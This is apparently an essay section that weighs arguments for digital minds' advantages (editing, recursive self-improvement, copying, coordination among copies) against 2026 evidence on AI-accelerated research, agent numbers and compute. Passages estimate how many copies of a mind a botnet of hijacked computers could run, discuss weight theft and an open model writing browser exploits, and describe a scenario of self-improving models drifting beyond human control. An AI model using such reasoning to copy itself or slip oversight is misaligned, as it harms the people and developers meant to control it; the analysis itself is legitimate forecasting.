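When rivals are all growing quickly, it helps to express a difference in hardware as a lead in time. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that Anthropic's spending on computing is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. At fourfold growth, spending rises by 10 per cent in about 25 days, so if spending is a fair guide to computing power, a company growing at that rate with 10 per cent more computing power than its rival is only about 25 days ahead.

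However, money doesn't always buy more chips, and a chip that one project is using is unavailable to others. The largest buyers reserve their supply well ahead. "Hyperscalers", the companies with the largest data centres, have committed nearly $2 trillion to AI hardware and memory, according to the journalist Anton Shilov (2026) in *Hyperscalers commit nearly $2 trillion to secure AI hardware and memory*. In September 2026 Huawei postponed selling its AI chips worldwide because demand within China exceeded what it could make, Shilov (2026) reported in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*.

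Governments also keep chips from rivals. American export controls limit both China's ability to buy chips and Huawei's ability to make them. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei will produce about one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia. One cause is a shortage of the fast memory that AI chips need. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will have 73 times as much usable memory of this kind as Huawei in 2026, and 11 times as much in 2028 as Chinese factories expand. The gap in computing power should close more slowly, because Nvidia's chips are likely to get more out of each unit of memory.

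In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) counted cooling units in satellite images to work out how much power the site's buildings could use, and combined this with records of chip sales. They concluded that Horinger was running about 113,000 Huawei chips, equivalent to 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The 90 per cent range is wide, from 36,000 to 141,000. Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world, has about 14 times Horinger's capacity.

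The gap in time is about two years. Epoch AI estimates that the world's largest AI data centre had the equivalent of about 80,000 H100s in August 2024, and Horinger reached that level in August 2026. Comparing single sites may exaggerate the gap between the two countries, though. According to Bogaart and colleagues, 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, a ratio of about seven to one.

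A few companies own most of the American share of the hardware. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Google had the most, largely because it designs its own chips. Ownership is becoming more concentrated, but these companies compete with one another.

Some of the companies with the strongest models, including OpenAI and Anthropic, mostly use hardware that other companies own. Anthropic, for instance, uses Colossus 1, which belongs to SpaceXAI, a rival developer. These companies have been able to increase their computing power faster than the world's total supply has grown because they started with a small share of it. If their share becomes large, which Epoch AI thinks could happen within a few years, they will be able to expand only about as fast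 as factories can make chips. Until then, their models' speed and size depend partly on suppliers that may also be competitors.

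## Editing, self-improvement and freedom from human biases

A digital mind is software, so its makers might be able to improve it by rewriting the way it works, even if they cannot get more chips. Nobody can do this to a human brain, although people can study, practise and take medicine. A digital mind that was good enough at programming might rewrite itself.

### What editing involves

Someone could edit an emulation by changing its simulated neurons, such as by weakening certain connections, which might imitate the effect of a drug or an operation. The editor wouldn't need to understand the whole brain, because they could experiment on copies. Sotala describes making thousands or even millions of copies, altering each one differently, testing them over a long period and keeping only those that improve. An editor who wanted an emulated translator to concentrate for longer might try a thousand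 small changes and give every copy the same year of translation work. Long tests make the editor more likely to notice harmful side effects, though some might appear only later.

This method needs a lot of hardware. Even at the lowest estimate of what one emulation requires, a data centre the size of Horinger could run only about 160 emulations at human speed.

A designed AI with readable code would be easier to edit. In Sotala's simplest case, an AGI that uses a standard algorithm finds a paper describing a faster version and switches to it. The effects of such a change may sometimes be provable in advance.

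The language models of 2026 don't fit this picture, although people designed them. A model consists largely of billions of numbers set during training, which an engineer can't read like ordinary code. Developers mostly change a model by training it further, or by changing the instructions and tools around it. For an editor, a language model is therefore more like an emulation than like Sotala's AGI, because it is easy to copy and test but hard to understand.

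### Better algorithms

Sotala divides self-improvement into better algorithms, new mental modules and altered motivation. His evidence on algorithms comes from a 2010 report by the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. Computers solved a benchmark problem in production planning about 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. An improvement of that size turns 82 years of computing into about a minute. Hardware became roughly 1,000 times faster, and algorithms became roughly 43,000 times more efficient. The two gains multiply, because the new program needs far fewer steps and the new computer also carries out each step faster:

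1,000 × 43,000 = 43,000,000

Over those 15 years, hardware speed doubled about once every 18 months, while the efficiency of the algorithms doubled about once a year.

One benchmark can show that software sometimes improves faster than hardware, but not that it usually does. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, Forethought, 2025) cites a survey of many kinds of algorithm applied to very large datasets. Close to half had barely improved over several decades. About a quarter had doubled in efficiency every one to three years, and another quarter had doubled more than once a year. The production-planning algorithms fall just inside the fastest quarter.

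The gain can also depend on the size of the problem. Finding duplicates in a list of 1,000 names by comparing every pair takes about 500,000 comparisons, while sorting the list first takes about 10,000, so sorting is 50 times faster. With a million names, it is 25,000 times faster. A benchmark with a large problem may therefore show a much bigger gain than most users would get.

Figures for AI itself are more relevant. Eth and Davidson report an estimate that, from 2012 to 2023, the computing power needed to train a language model to a given standard halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. For image recognition, the halving time was about 16 months between 2012 and 2019. These figures are evidence that AI software had a lot of room for improvement, but not that an AI could find the improvements, since human researchers made nearly all of them.

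### New modules and altered motives

A mental module is a part of a mind that specializes in one kind of information. Psychologists have proposed that people have modules for recognizing faces, detecting cheats and learning language, among many others. A module can exploit regularities in its subject, so it is usually more efficient than a general method. Sotala argues that a mind able to design new modules might eventually outperform people in any field, even on hardware no better than a brain. A better module for designing modules would help most, because it would improve every module designed after it.

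Sotala's most vivid example is the codic cortex, an imagined sense for computer code. People see a blue cup as blue in both yellow and red light because human vision picks out what stays the same. In the same way, a mind with a codic cortex would perceive two differently written programs for the same calculation as one thing. Nobody has built such a module, yet language models have become very good at programming by training on text and code. This partly supports Sotala, since digital minds did acquire a skill that evolution had not prepared people for. But it suggests that training can produce new abilities without anyone designing a module for them.

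Editing could also change a mind's motivation. People get bored, put things off and burn out, but an editor might remove the neural effects of boredom from an emulation, or restart it from a copy made when it was rested.

The main risk is wireheading. An emulation distressed by the deaths of its friends might give itself the delusion that they are still alive. It would feel better without having helped its friends, and it might no longer want to reverse the change. A mind could also damage its goals by accident. An emulated accountant who deleted boredom might also lose the impatience that made them look for quicker methods. Sotala suggests that a mind could try to prove that a change leaves its goals intact, or test the change on copies first. Both precautions are harder for a mind that can't say exactly what its goals are, and most people can't, so most emulations couldn't either.

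### How improvement could feed on itself

In Sotala's example of recursive self-improvement, an AGI edits itself to recognize patterns better, then finds inefficiencies in its own code that it had missed. Correcting them frees computing time, which the AGI uses to find more inefficiencies. Humans have done something similar by inventing technologies and institutions that helped them invent others, but the core of the human brain has stayed the same.

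The loop may speed up or die out. Each improvement makes the AI a better researcher, but the next improvement is usually harder to find. Eth and Davidson illustrate this with a simple model in which hardware is fixed. One AI writes one research paper a month, and two papers contain enough ideas to double the efficiency of AI software. The same computers can then run two AIs, which write two papers a month. Whether the loop then speeds up or dies out depends on how many papers the next doubling requires.

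| AIs at work | If the papers needed triple each time | If they double | If they rise by half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 papers, 2 months | 2 papers, 2 months | 2 papers, 2 months |
| 2 | 6 papers, 3 months | 4 papers, 2 months | 3 papers, 1.5 months |
| 4 | 18 papers, 4.5 months | 8 papers, 2 months | 4.5 papers, 1.1 months |
| 8 | 54 papers, 6.8 months | 16 papers, 2 months | 6.75 papers, 0.8 months |

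If the number of papers triples, progress slows. If it rises by only half, each doubling takes three-quarters as long as the one before, and infinitely many doublings would fit into eight months. Physical limits would eventually stop this, but nobody knows how far above human level they are. Unlike the speed explosion, this loop can continue without new chip factories.

Sotala gives two reasons why minds might be hard to edit: unpredictable behaviour and the lack of a compact theory of intelligence. Both could slow the self-improvement loop, but neither has prevented rapid progress in language models. Developers who can't calculate what a change will do try it on a small model and, if it works, on a larger one. This trial and error uses computing power, so the loop may still depend on hardware.

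### Do improvements get too hard to find?

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad argues that the self-improvement loop would probably slow down. He compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks. The first fish are easy to catch, but those that remain are deeper and warier. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, produced more than 40 drugs that American regulators approved. By the 2000s, the same amount produced less than one. An AI might remember more of the literature than a human researcher, but this would not replace the easy discoveries that researchers have already made.

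Thorstad also disputes Chalmers's evidence that more intelligent designers produce at least proportionately more intelligent machines. Chalmers gave the example of the computing pioneer Alan Turing, who he said was only slightly more able than an average person, but who designed a computer when the average person designed nothing of importance. Thorstad replies that this is one observation, from a time when the easiest discoveries were still available. An intelligence explosion would need returns to stay high over many rounds of improvement.

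Eth and Davidson agree that ideas get harder to find, but they argue that the number of AI researchers might grow fast enough to compensate. They measure the balance with a number, r, which is how many times software doubles in capability for each doubling of all the research done so far. In their model, each doubling of software takes this many times as long as the previous one:

2^(1/r − 1)

Progress speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if r is below 1. Suppose the first doubling takes a month. If r is 3, the next three take 19, 12 and 7.6 days. If r is 0.7, they take 41, 55 and 74 days.

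Falling productivity doesn't settle the matter, as one of Thorstad's own examples shows. Between 1971 and 2014, the research effort needed to keep doubling the number of transistors on a chip every two years grew 18-fold. That is about four doublings of effort, while the number of transistors doubled about 21 times. By this rough calculation, r for chips was about 5, meaning that each doubling of effort produced about five doublings of output even though research became much less productive.

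For software, the evidence is less clear. Eth and Davidson cite Epoch AI's estimates of r: 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.4 for image recognition and 3.5 for programs that solve a standard kind of logic puzzle. The plausible range for image recognition alone is 0.8 to 2.4. The production-planning benchmark used linear programming, so even a field with a 43,000-fold gain was barely above the threshold.

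Eth and Davidson put r for AI software at about 1 to 4, after allowing for improvements that make models more capable as well as cheaper. They then lower it to between 0.5 and 2, because past researchers had ever more hardware for experiments and the AIs in their scenario would not. These adjustments are informed guesses, and the final range allows for either an explosion or a slowdown. They measure research effort by the number of human researchers, and their model assumes that AIs can do all the research and that twice as many AIs do twice as much of it.

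Thorstad's point about bottlenecks is therefore harder to answer than his point about fishing. AIs might run out of computing power for experiments, or have to wait months for each new model to train. Eth and Davidson reply that better software reduces the computing power each experiment needs, and that small experiments can substitute for large ones. OpenAI, for instance, predicted some properties of its GPT-4 model from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. If training became 30 times more efficient, a company could make its next model ten times larger and still train it in a third of the time. These replies are plausible, but no one has tested them at the scale at which they would need to work.

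Thorstad also argues that exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in performance, for example in chess ratings. Whether the gains are linear depends on the scale. Under the usual chess rating system, every extra 400 points multiplies a player's odds against a given opponent by about ten, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in odds. Thorstad invited his opponents to name a measure of ability that grows exponentially. A good candidate now comes from the evaluation group METR, which measures how long a task would take a person and whether an AI can complete it. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* gives a figure of about four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024. By 2026, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, METR had found that Claude Mythos Preview could work for at least 16 hours.

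The two sides differ less in practice than the words "explosion" and "fizzle" suggest. Even with r at 0.7, software would become about 30 times better in the first year after AIs took over the research.

### Human errors and machine errors

Freedom from human biases is separate from the ability to edit oneself. A mind could reason better than people without that ability, and a mind with it might still keep its biases. Sotala thought that an AGI might never have human biases, and that an emulation could try to remove its own.

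One of Sotala's examples is the habit of answering an easier question than the one at hand. Someone guessing how much a company will grow in five years may extend its past growth without considering why it might stop. Sotala also cites the theory that people evolved to hold beliefs that help them socially. For example, someone who overestimates their own chances may attract allies more easily.

Muehlhauser and Salamon illustrated the point with *Homo economicus*, the perfectly rational person of economic theory. They asked readers to imagine being able to keep to a diet, or to carry out the best plan even if it was tedious. They thought engineers could program many kinds of machine intelligence to be much closer to this ideal than people are.

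The argument that AI could be free of human biases is strongest for a system whose designers write its rules of reasoning. Language models learn largely from human writing, so they can pick up human mistakes along with human knowledge. Training can also leave them with weaknesses of their own. In 2026, several research groups tested how well models judge what is worth doing, with mixed results.

Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, gave models 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals and compared their preferences with those of experienced researchers. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50 per cent. Human agreement was about 77 per cent. Zhong, Xu, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, had six models write research proposals using only literature available by 2025, and compared more than 90,000 of these with what scientists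 published in 2026. The models chose similar broad directions but fell far behind on concrete approaches.

Both tests use human choices as the standard, so a model with better judgement than the experts would also lose marks. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) compared models with a leading political scientist's published work and found that the newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to choose better questions. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six models on ordinary work tasks from its own office, and none met the standard it expects of employees.

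These tests show that a digital mind can be excellent at carrying out a plan but mediocre at choosing one. Such a mind is not yet *Homo economicus*, which would need to be good at both. None of the tests measures the specific biases on Sotala's list.

### AI research by AI in 2026

The ability to choose good research also affects how much AI can speed up its own development. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026), Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. The estimate relies on ratings from the company's own models, and people still supervised the work.

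Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) ran a more controlled test in *TasteVal*. They gave 20 models, released between 2023 and 2026, eight open-ended problems in AI research. The model under test designed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI, the same in every run, wrote the code, so the models' programming skill did not affect the comparison. Each run was limited to 40 hours of computing on an H100 chip or 120 hours overall, whichever came first. They also recruited 24 human experts and compared the models with the best human attempt at each problem.

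Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts, so it would need about ten hours of computing to reach a score that took an expert 23. The estimate is quite uncertain, with a 95 per cent range of 1.15 to 4.37, but even the bottom of that range is above the human level. The efficiency of the best models had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

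This result weakens the objection that a shortage of computing power would stop the loop, because better-chosen experiments need less computing. However, although the newer models reached good results with much less computing, their final scores showed no such acceleration and continued to double about every 14.6 months. TasteVal also gave the models their problems, so it didn't test how well they choose questions, which Hall and Myers found to be models' weakest skill.

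Faster work by researchers doesn't translate directly into equally faster progress. By Amdahl's law, someone who spends half their week writing code works only about 1.8 times as fast overall if AI makes that half eight times faster. Thomas Kwa of METR made much the same argument in July 2026, when he said that an eightfold rise in the amount of code at Anthropic need not mean an eightfold gain in research. The right conversion is uncertain. Anthropic had suggested that doubling overall progress would take about ten times the productivity gain it was then observing. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this and offers a guess that making researchers' labour about five times faster would be enough.

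METR staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, studying internal data and interviewing about 15 employees to measure how fast the company's models were improving. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main estimate as 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent range of 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI, and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration in the next year.

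This is the best evidence so far that AI speeds up AI development, but outsiders can check little of it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. A doubled pace also doesn't show whether r is above 1, because the speedup could stop there or could be an early stage of a loop that keeps accelerating. To tell which, METR would need to see whether the pace keeps rising as AI does more of the work.

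### Who does the editing

The self-improving mind Sotala describes can access its own source code and decides what to change. In 2026, Claude may write code and design experiments that improve the next Claude model, but Anthropic decides which changes to keep, pays for the training and owns the result. The older model does not become more capable by helping to build its successor. Editability may therefore benefit the developer more than the AI.

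In most everyday use, people also still choose the goals. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyses about 400,000 programming sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. In a typical session, a person made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of those about how to do it. Claude also did more work per instruction for people who knew more about the subject. Much of the benefit so far has therefore gone to skilled humans, although according to the lists, humans would fall behind.

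Developers can also keep their improvements secret. Anyone can use a published algorithm, but a company may never publish its best ones. Anthropic said it redacted parts of METR's report to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Better software can therefore give one developer a lead over others, at least until they discover the same methods.

This division of labour could change as AI leads more of the research. As a model proposes more changes, people find it harder to examine each one, and the model increasingly makes the real choice. The Decoder describes Anthropic's scenario of full recursive self-improvement, in which only computing power limits the pace. There, rare flaws in the models' goals could become more common and harder to understand with each generation, until people lost control. Sotala had worried that a mind might damage its own goals by editing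 them. A company that lets its models design their successors runs a similar risk, but to its own goals as well as the models'.

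## Copying minds and skills

When a company improves a digital mind, it can run copies of the improved version in thousands of places at once. Copying therefore multiplies the other advantages on the lists, because an improvement to one mind can spread to others within minutes.

### Raising a worker and copying one

A child takes nine months to gestate and then, as Sotala points out, two or even three decades to become a productive worker. Raising one for 18 years in the United States cost between $216,000 and $252,000, by the figures he used. A digital mind is a file, so it can be copied quickly. An AI model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. A 100-gigabit-per-second link inside a data centre can transfer that in 80 seconds, and the copy has everything the original had learned.

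Sotala writes that a copy costs nothing except access to hardware, but this leaves out the cost of developing the first mind. If that were $1 billion, the development cost per copy would be $100 million for ten copies, far more than the cost of raising any child. It would fall to the cost of raising one American at about 4,300 copies, and to $1,000 at a million. A country that wants a million surgeons has to train a million people, but with digital minds it would pay for the training only once.

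A stored copy does no work, though, so the number of working copies depends on hardware, much as the size of the human population depends on food and medicine. Hardware used to run an extra copy can't also speed up an existing mind, so an owner has to choose between more minds and faster ones.

Language models make better use of hardware than this comparison suggests. A server loads a model's parameters into memory once and uses them for many conversations at once. Each extra conversation needs only memory for its own text and a share of processor time. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how many agents a system can run simultaneously by replaying real coding jobs on it and adding agents until they become too slow. It reports the result per megawatt because electricity increasingly limits how much AI anyone can run.

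### Whole minds and separate skills

Copying a whole mind adds a worker, while transferring a skill improves an existing one. Suppose a hospital has a digital nurse who speaks only English and a digital interpreter who speaks Polish, but needs a Polish-speaking nurse. Copying can give it more English-speaking nurses or more interpreters. Skill transfer would teach the nurse Polish without changing her memories or goals.

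Sotala treats skill transfer as a special case of copying, in which someone copies only part of a mind. In practice this is much harder than copying a whole mind, which, like any file, can be copied without knowing what is in it. To transfer a skill, someone has to find the part of the mind that holds it, and that part has to work in the mind that receives it. For example, an emulated human interpreter's knowledge of Polish is probably spread over many neural connections that also store other things, and no two brains have the same connections. Transfer should be easiest between copies of the same mind that separated recently.

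Sotala therefore expects transfer to work only to the extent that skills are stored in self-contained modules. In the most extreme case, which he takes from Bostrom, a whole population would keep its skills in a few shared modules, and each mind would learn very little for itself.

Developers can already move some skills between language models. An adapter, a small set of extra parameters trained for one task, works with any copy of the model it was made for, much as Sotala imagined, but is normally useless with a different model. Written instructions work with any model that can read them, but people can share skills this way too. Developers can also pass some of an older model's abilities to a new one, but this requires training the new model on the older one's answers.

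Skills are therefore easier to transfer between copies of one model than between different models. This favours models that are already common, since an adapter for a popular model has more potential users.

### Where the 12,000 copies come from

In his 2012 article, Sotala estimates how many copies of itself a single mind could make, assuming it runs on a botnet, a network of computers that an attacker has taken over with malicious software. He had quoted the same figures for botnets in his 2010 paper but had not calculated a number of copies.

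He estimated the power of an ordinary computer from Folding@home, a project in which volunteers let scientists use their computers. Its 290,000 active machines together reached about 10¹⁵ FLOPS.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One volunteer's computer | 10¹⁵ ÷ 290,000 | 3.4 × 10⁹ FLOPS |
| One future computer | × 100 | 3.4 × 10¹¹ FLOPS |
| The whole botnet | × 350,000 | 1.2 × 10¹⁷ FLOPS |
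| Copies of the mind | ÷ 10¹³ | about 12,000 |

Sotala calls this estimate "relatively conservative" because it assumes the mind is no better at hacking than the best human criminals of the time. The estimate is generous in other ways. He cites one study in which botnets rarely had more than a few thousand working machines and another in which they could reach 350,000, and uses the larger number. He doesn't explain why a mind would need 10¹³ FLOPS, a figure between the published AGI estimates of 10¹¹ and 10¹⁴.

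The number of copies changes enormously with these two choices:

| FLOPS per mind | Copies on 350,000 computers | Copies on 3,000 computers |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹¹ | 1.2 million | 10,000 |
| 10¹³ | 12,000 | 100 |
| 10¹⁴ | 1,200 | 10 |
| 10¹⁸ | 0.12 | 0.001 |

The computing power needed per mind is the most important assumption, because estimates of it vary the most. At 10¹⁸ FLOPS, the least an emulation might need, all 350,000 computers together could run one emulation at about an eighth of human speed. The estimate of 12,000 therefore applies only to an efficient AGI.

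Network delays would slow even an efficient AGI. Dividing 350,000 computers among 12,000 copies gives each copy about 29 machines in different people's homes. Folding@home could send every volunteer a separate piece of work, but the parts of a mind may need to exchange results constantly. If each exchange takes a fiftieth of a second and one second of thought requires 10,000 exchanges in a row, that second takes more than three minutes.

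Better hardware has since made the estimate somewhat more plausible. A mid-range gaming card now exceeds 10¹³ FLOPS, so a mind the size Sotala assumed might fit on one home computer. But the computing power of data centres has grown much more. His whole botnet would have had less than a thousandth of the computing power of Huawei's site at Horinger, though the Horinger figure counts less precise operations. A mind that wanted many copies would now gain far more from renting data-centre chips than from breaking into home computers.

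### How many agents the chips can run

Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, did the same kind of calculation for chips that companies plan to make. They estimated how many of Nvidia's GB300 chips, or their equivalents, could be made with the expected supply of fast memory from 2025 to 2027. They then multiplied this by the number of agents that one chip can run at once, counting each continuously running session of a model as an agent.

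With the most capable models, these agents could work as many hours as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. That would take roughly 33 million to 167 million agents, since an agent that never stops works 168 hours a week and an employee works about 40. With the cheaper model DeepSeek V4 Pro, the same chips could run about 1.9 billion agents. The United States has an estimated 100 million knowledge workers. This compares only hours, and an hour of an agent's work may be worth much more or much less than an hour of a person's.

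The limit also rises faster than the supply of computing power. Li's growth figures imply that each unit of computing power can run about 1.8 times as many agents as it could a year earlier. Bogaart and colleagues note that chips can improve much more at running models than they do in raw speed.

Demand can still grow too fast for this to last. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the value of the coding agents that OpenAI's researchers use has recently doubled about every month. At that rate, it would grow about 4,000-fold in a year. The researchers could sustain that growth only briefly by taking a larger share of the company's chips.

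### Hanson's argument about wages

Hanson argued in 1994 that copying would lower wages. Copying a worker is profitable as long as the new copy earns more than its hardware costs. Each new copy competes with the existing ones for work, so wages fall until they barely cover the hardware. Employers will mostly hire copies of whichever capable mind accepts the lowest wage.

Suppose human bookkeepers earn $40 an hour, the hardware for a digital bookkeeper costs $4 an hour, and the hourly wage falls by $4 for every 10,000 digital bookkeepers who start work.

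| Copies at work | Hourly wage | Left per copy after hardware | Left for all copies together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $36 | $32 | $320,000 an hour |
| 45,000 | $22 | $18 | $810,000 an hour |
| 90,000 | $4 | $0 | $0 |

If anyone may make copies, copying continues until there are 90,000. A company that owned the only copyable bookkeeper would stop at 45,000, because more copies would reduce its total profit. Hanson's result therefore requires competition among the people making copies, or among the copies themselves.

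The example also casts doubt on Sotala's expectation, taken from Hanson, that such workers would be rich as a group. The 90,000 bookkeepers together earn $360,000 an hour but spend all of it on hardware. The group may be rich if it owns the computers, because it effectively pays this rent to itself, but if it rents them from someone else, the owner gets the money. The workers' wealth would therefore depend at least as much on who owned the hardware as on how well they co-operated.

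Human bookkeepers couldn't live on $4 an hour. Sotala also quotes Hanson's forecast of "insectlike urban densities", with many billions of digital minds in the space of one skyscraper and rents nearby far too high for most humans.

The AI agents of 2026 don't earn wages. Customers pay the company that runs the model, and that company pays for the chips. The nearest thing to a wage is the price of using an agent. Hanson's argument implies that this price should fall towards the cost of the hardware if enough companies offer similar agents.

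Figures from Li and Bye help to test this. If only a fifth of the planned computing power served paying customers at current prices, it would bring in $2.6 trillion to $5.3 trillion a year. The leading developers' revenue would reach about $1 trillion a year by the end of 2027 if it kept growing fivefold annually. If customers spent only that much, prices would have to fall to between 20% and 40% of their current level for the companies to sell all the capacity set aside for customers. Li and Bye also think a glut of agents is possible. For now, though, the shortage that Sevilla described helps to keep prices up.

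### The AI that is 10 per cent better

Muehlhauser and Salamon argued in their 2012 chapter that if one AI becomes 10 per cent better than other AIs at earning money from the same hardware, people can replace all the others with copies of it. They contrasted this with education, which improves only the work of the person who receives it.

Such a small improvement could be enough under Hanson's argument. Once wages have fallen to the cost of hardware, an ordinary digital bookkeeper earns $4 an hour and pays $4 for its computer. The improved one earns $4.40, so whoever runs it can offer $4.10 for the computer, which the ordinary one can't afford. If wages were still $22, the ordinary bookkeeper could match the offer and might stay in work for years. Replacement is therefore quickest where competition has already removed almost everyone's profit.

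In the end, copies of the improved AI run on all 90,000 computers. So far, this means only that one design has become the most common, not that one AI has taken over. If 500 companies run the copies, each company's copies do that company's work, and the companies still compete for customers. They may even pass the whole 10 per cent on to their customers in lower prices.

In the bakery town, a baker can divide a sourdough starter again and again, and each portion grows as long as someone feeds it flour. If one starter makes slightly better bread, every bakery may soon use it, but that gives no bakery control over the others.

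The 90,000 copies would amount to one powerful agent only if they pursued the same goals and controlled the money and computers they use. If a company ran all of them for its own purposes, the company would have similar power, rather than the copies. An agent can also be powerful without relying on a single model. A government could use a dozen different models and still be much stronger than the users of the most popular one.

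The 10 per cent example is therefore good evidence that the population of digital minds could quickly become very uniform, but weak evidence that one of them would dominate, because it does not address who owns the copies or what they want.

### One model, many employers

AI companies already run thousands of instances of the same model for customers who compete with each other. Two law firms on opposite sides of a case can both use Claude, perhaps on the same chips, and each instance works on its own client's documents.

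Most users also run very few copies at a time. Jellyfish Research's *Measuring AI Agent Concurrency* tracked users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, over 30 days and found that 84 per cent never had more than two sessions open at once. The data cover only Claude Code, but they are consistent with one very common design working for many separate employers.

A single employer can also direct hundreds of copies. Constantin (2026), in *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown*, describes Anthropic's search for new systems involving reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. The company's biologists gave agents running Claude Mythos 5 one research brief and a database of 1.9 billion protein clusters. For each task, one agent planned and did the work and a second reviewed it. Agents could also open new tasks.

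The search took 21.5 hours and 949 agent sessions. The agents found about 200,000 clusters of the enzymes, scored 3,564 families of possible partner genes and wrote 19 reports for people to review. One agent, reading the DNA beside an unusual enzyme, noticed a repeating pattern like the ones in CRISPR, the bacterial system that scientists adapted for editing genes. Before reporting the find, the agent worked out how many repeats there were and looked for matches among known systems and in published papers. Nobody yet knows what the new system does.

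Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) describes the human contribution as "only high-level direction", but the agents worked as a team because Anthropic gave them a common brief and software that passed tasks and reports between them. Many other instances with the same design were working for Anthropic's customers that day. The search doesn't show whether copies would pursue a common aim if nobody had assigned them one.

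### Copies that leave their owner

A mind that its owner can copy in minutes is also easy for others to copy. A developer may publish a model's weights, the parameters it learned in training, and anyone with enough hardware can then run it. A thief may also copy the weights. A terabyte that crosses a data centre in 80 seconds would take about 22 hours over a 100-megabit-per-second home connection, which is still fast enough for theft to be practical. The owner may not notice the theft, because the original is still there.

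Copying can therefore shorten a lead as well as extend one. A developer whose better model puts it a year ahead loses most of that lead if a rival obtains the weights, although the rival still needs chips to run them and may not know how to make the next model. Developers who publish their models lag behind the leaders, but nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it.

Published models can also do some of the hacking that Sotala had in mind. Bogaart and colleagues report a controlled test in which GLM 5.3, a model with published weights, developed working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. It worked backwards from security fixes that had not yet reached users. Firefox has more than 200 million users, so such an attack could in principle reach far more computers than the 350,000 in Sotala's botnet. But the largest models of 2026 would run poorly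 on those computers, because they need much more memory than most home machines have.

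## Coordination among copies

Thousands of copies of one mind form a single powerful agent only if they pursue the same goal. Coordination is therefore the listed advantage that comes closest to supporting one dominant AI. Sotala thought copies might cooperate perfectly, which large groups of people rarely do.

### The free-rider problem

The economist Mancur Olson showed in 1965 why large groups of rational, selfish people find it hard to cooperate even when they all want the same thing. The difficulty arises with public goods, which benefit everyone in a group, including those who did nothing to provide them. Sotala uses this argument to explain what copies would gain.

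Suppose the forty old bakeries could lobby the town council for a car park near their shops. Every $1,000 of lobbying brings the bakers $4,000 in extra profit, spread equally, so each bakery gets $100. One baker's choice then looks like this:

| | The other 39 all pay | Nobody else pays |
|---|---|---|
| The baker pays $1,000 | Gains $3,000 | Loses $900 |
| The baker pays nothing | Gains $3,900 | Gains nothing |

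The baker is $900 better off paying nothing, whatever the others do. All forty can work this out, so nobody pays, and each misses a gain of $3,000.

A big firm may pay for lobbying that benefits everyone. A chain that owned 15 of the forty shops would get back $1,500 for every $1,000 it spent, so it would lobby even if the other 25 shops paid nothing. It would stop when another $1,000 brought it less than $1,000, even if the bakers as a whole would still gain from more lobbying. Small groups also find it easier to make their members contribute, so they often have an advantage over large ones.

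Shared goals remove the problem. If every baker cared only about the total profit of all forty, each would pay $1,000 to gain the group $4,000. They would need no contract, and nobody would have to check the accounts or punish bakers who didn't pay.

Sotala argues that designers could build minds without self-interest. He concedes that even a mind that nobody meant to be selfish may come to want to survive, because it has to exist to pursue its goals. But if a thousand copies pursue the same goal, losing one reduces their workforce by only about a thousandth. A copy clan could then become the "society of agents working in perfect coordination" that Sotala had imagined in 2010. He compared the exchange of information among the copies to communication between parts of one brain.

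### Identical minds with conflicting goals

Two copies of a program can have identical code and still want incompatible things. Suppose their owner has a computer that can run only one of them. If each copy wants "my own survival", they are in conflict, because "my" refers to a different copy in each case.

If two copies of an AI both want there to be more paperclips in the world, they have no reason to fight. Their owner can switch off either one, and the copy that knows less about making paperclips should volunteer to be switched off.

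Emulations would probably start with goals of the first kind, since most people care about their own survival. An AGI might have either kind, depending on its design and training. For the language models of 2026, much of the goal comes from the user's instructions, so two instances of one model can easily have opposite aims.

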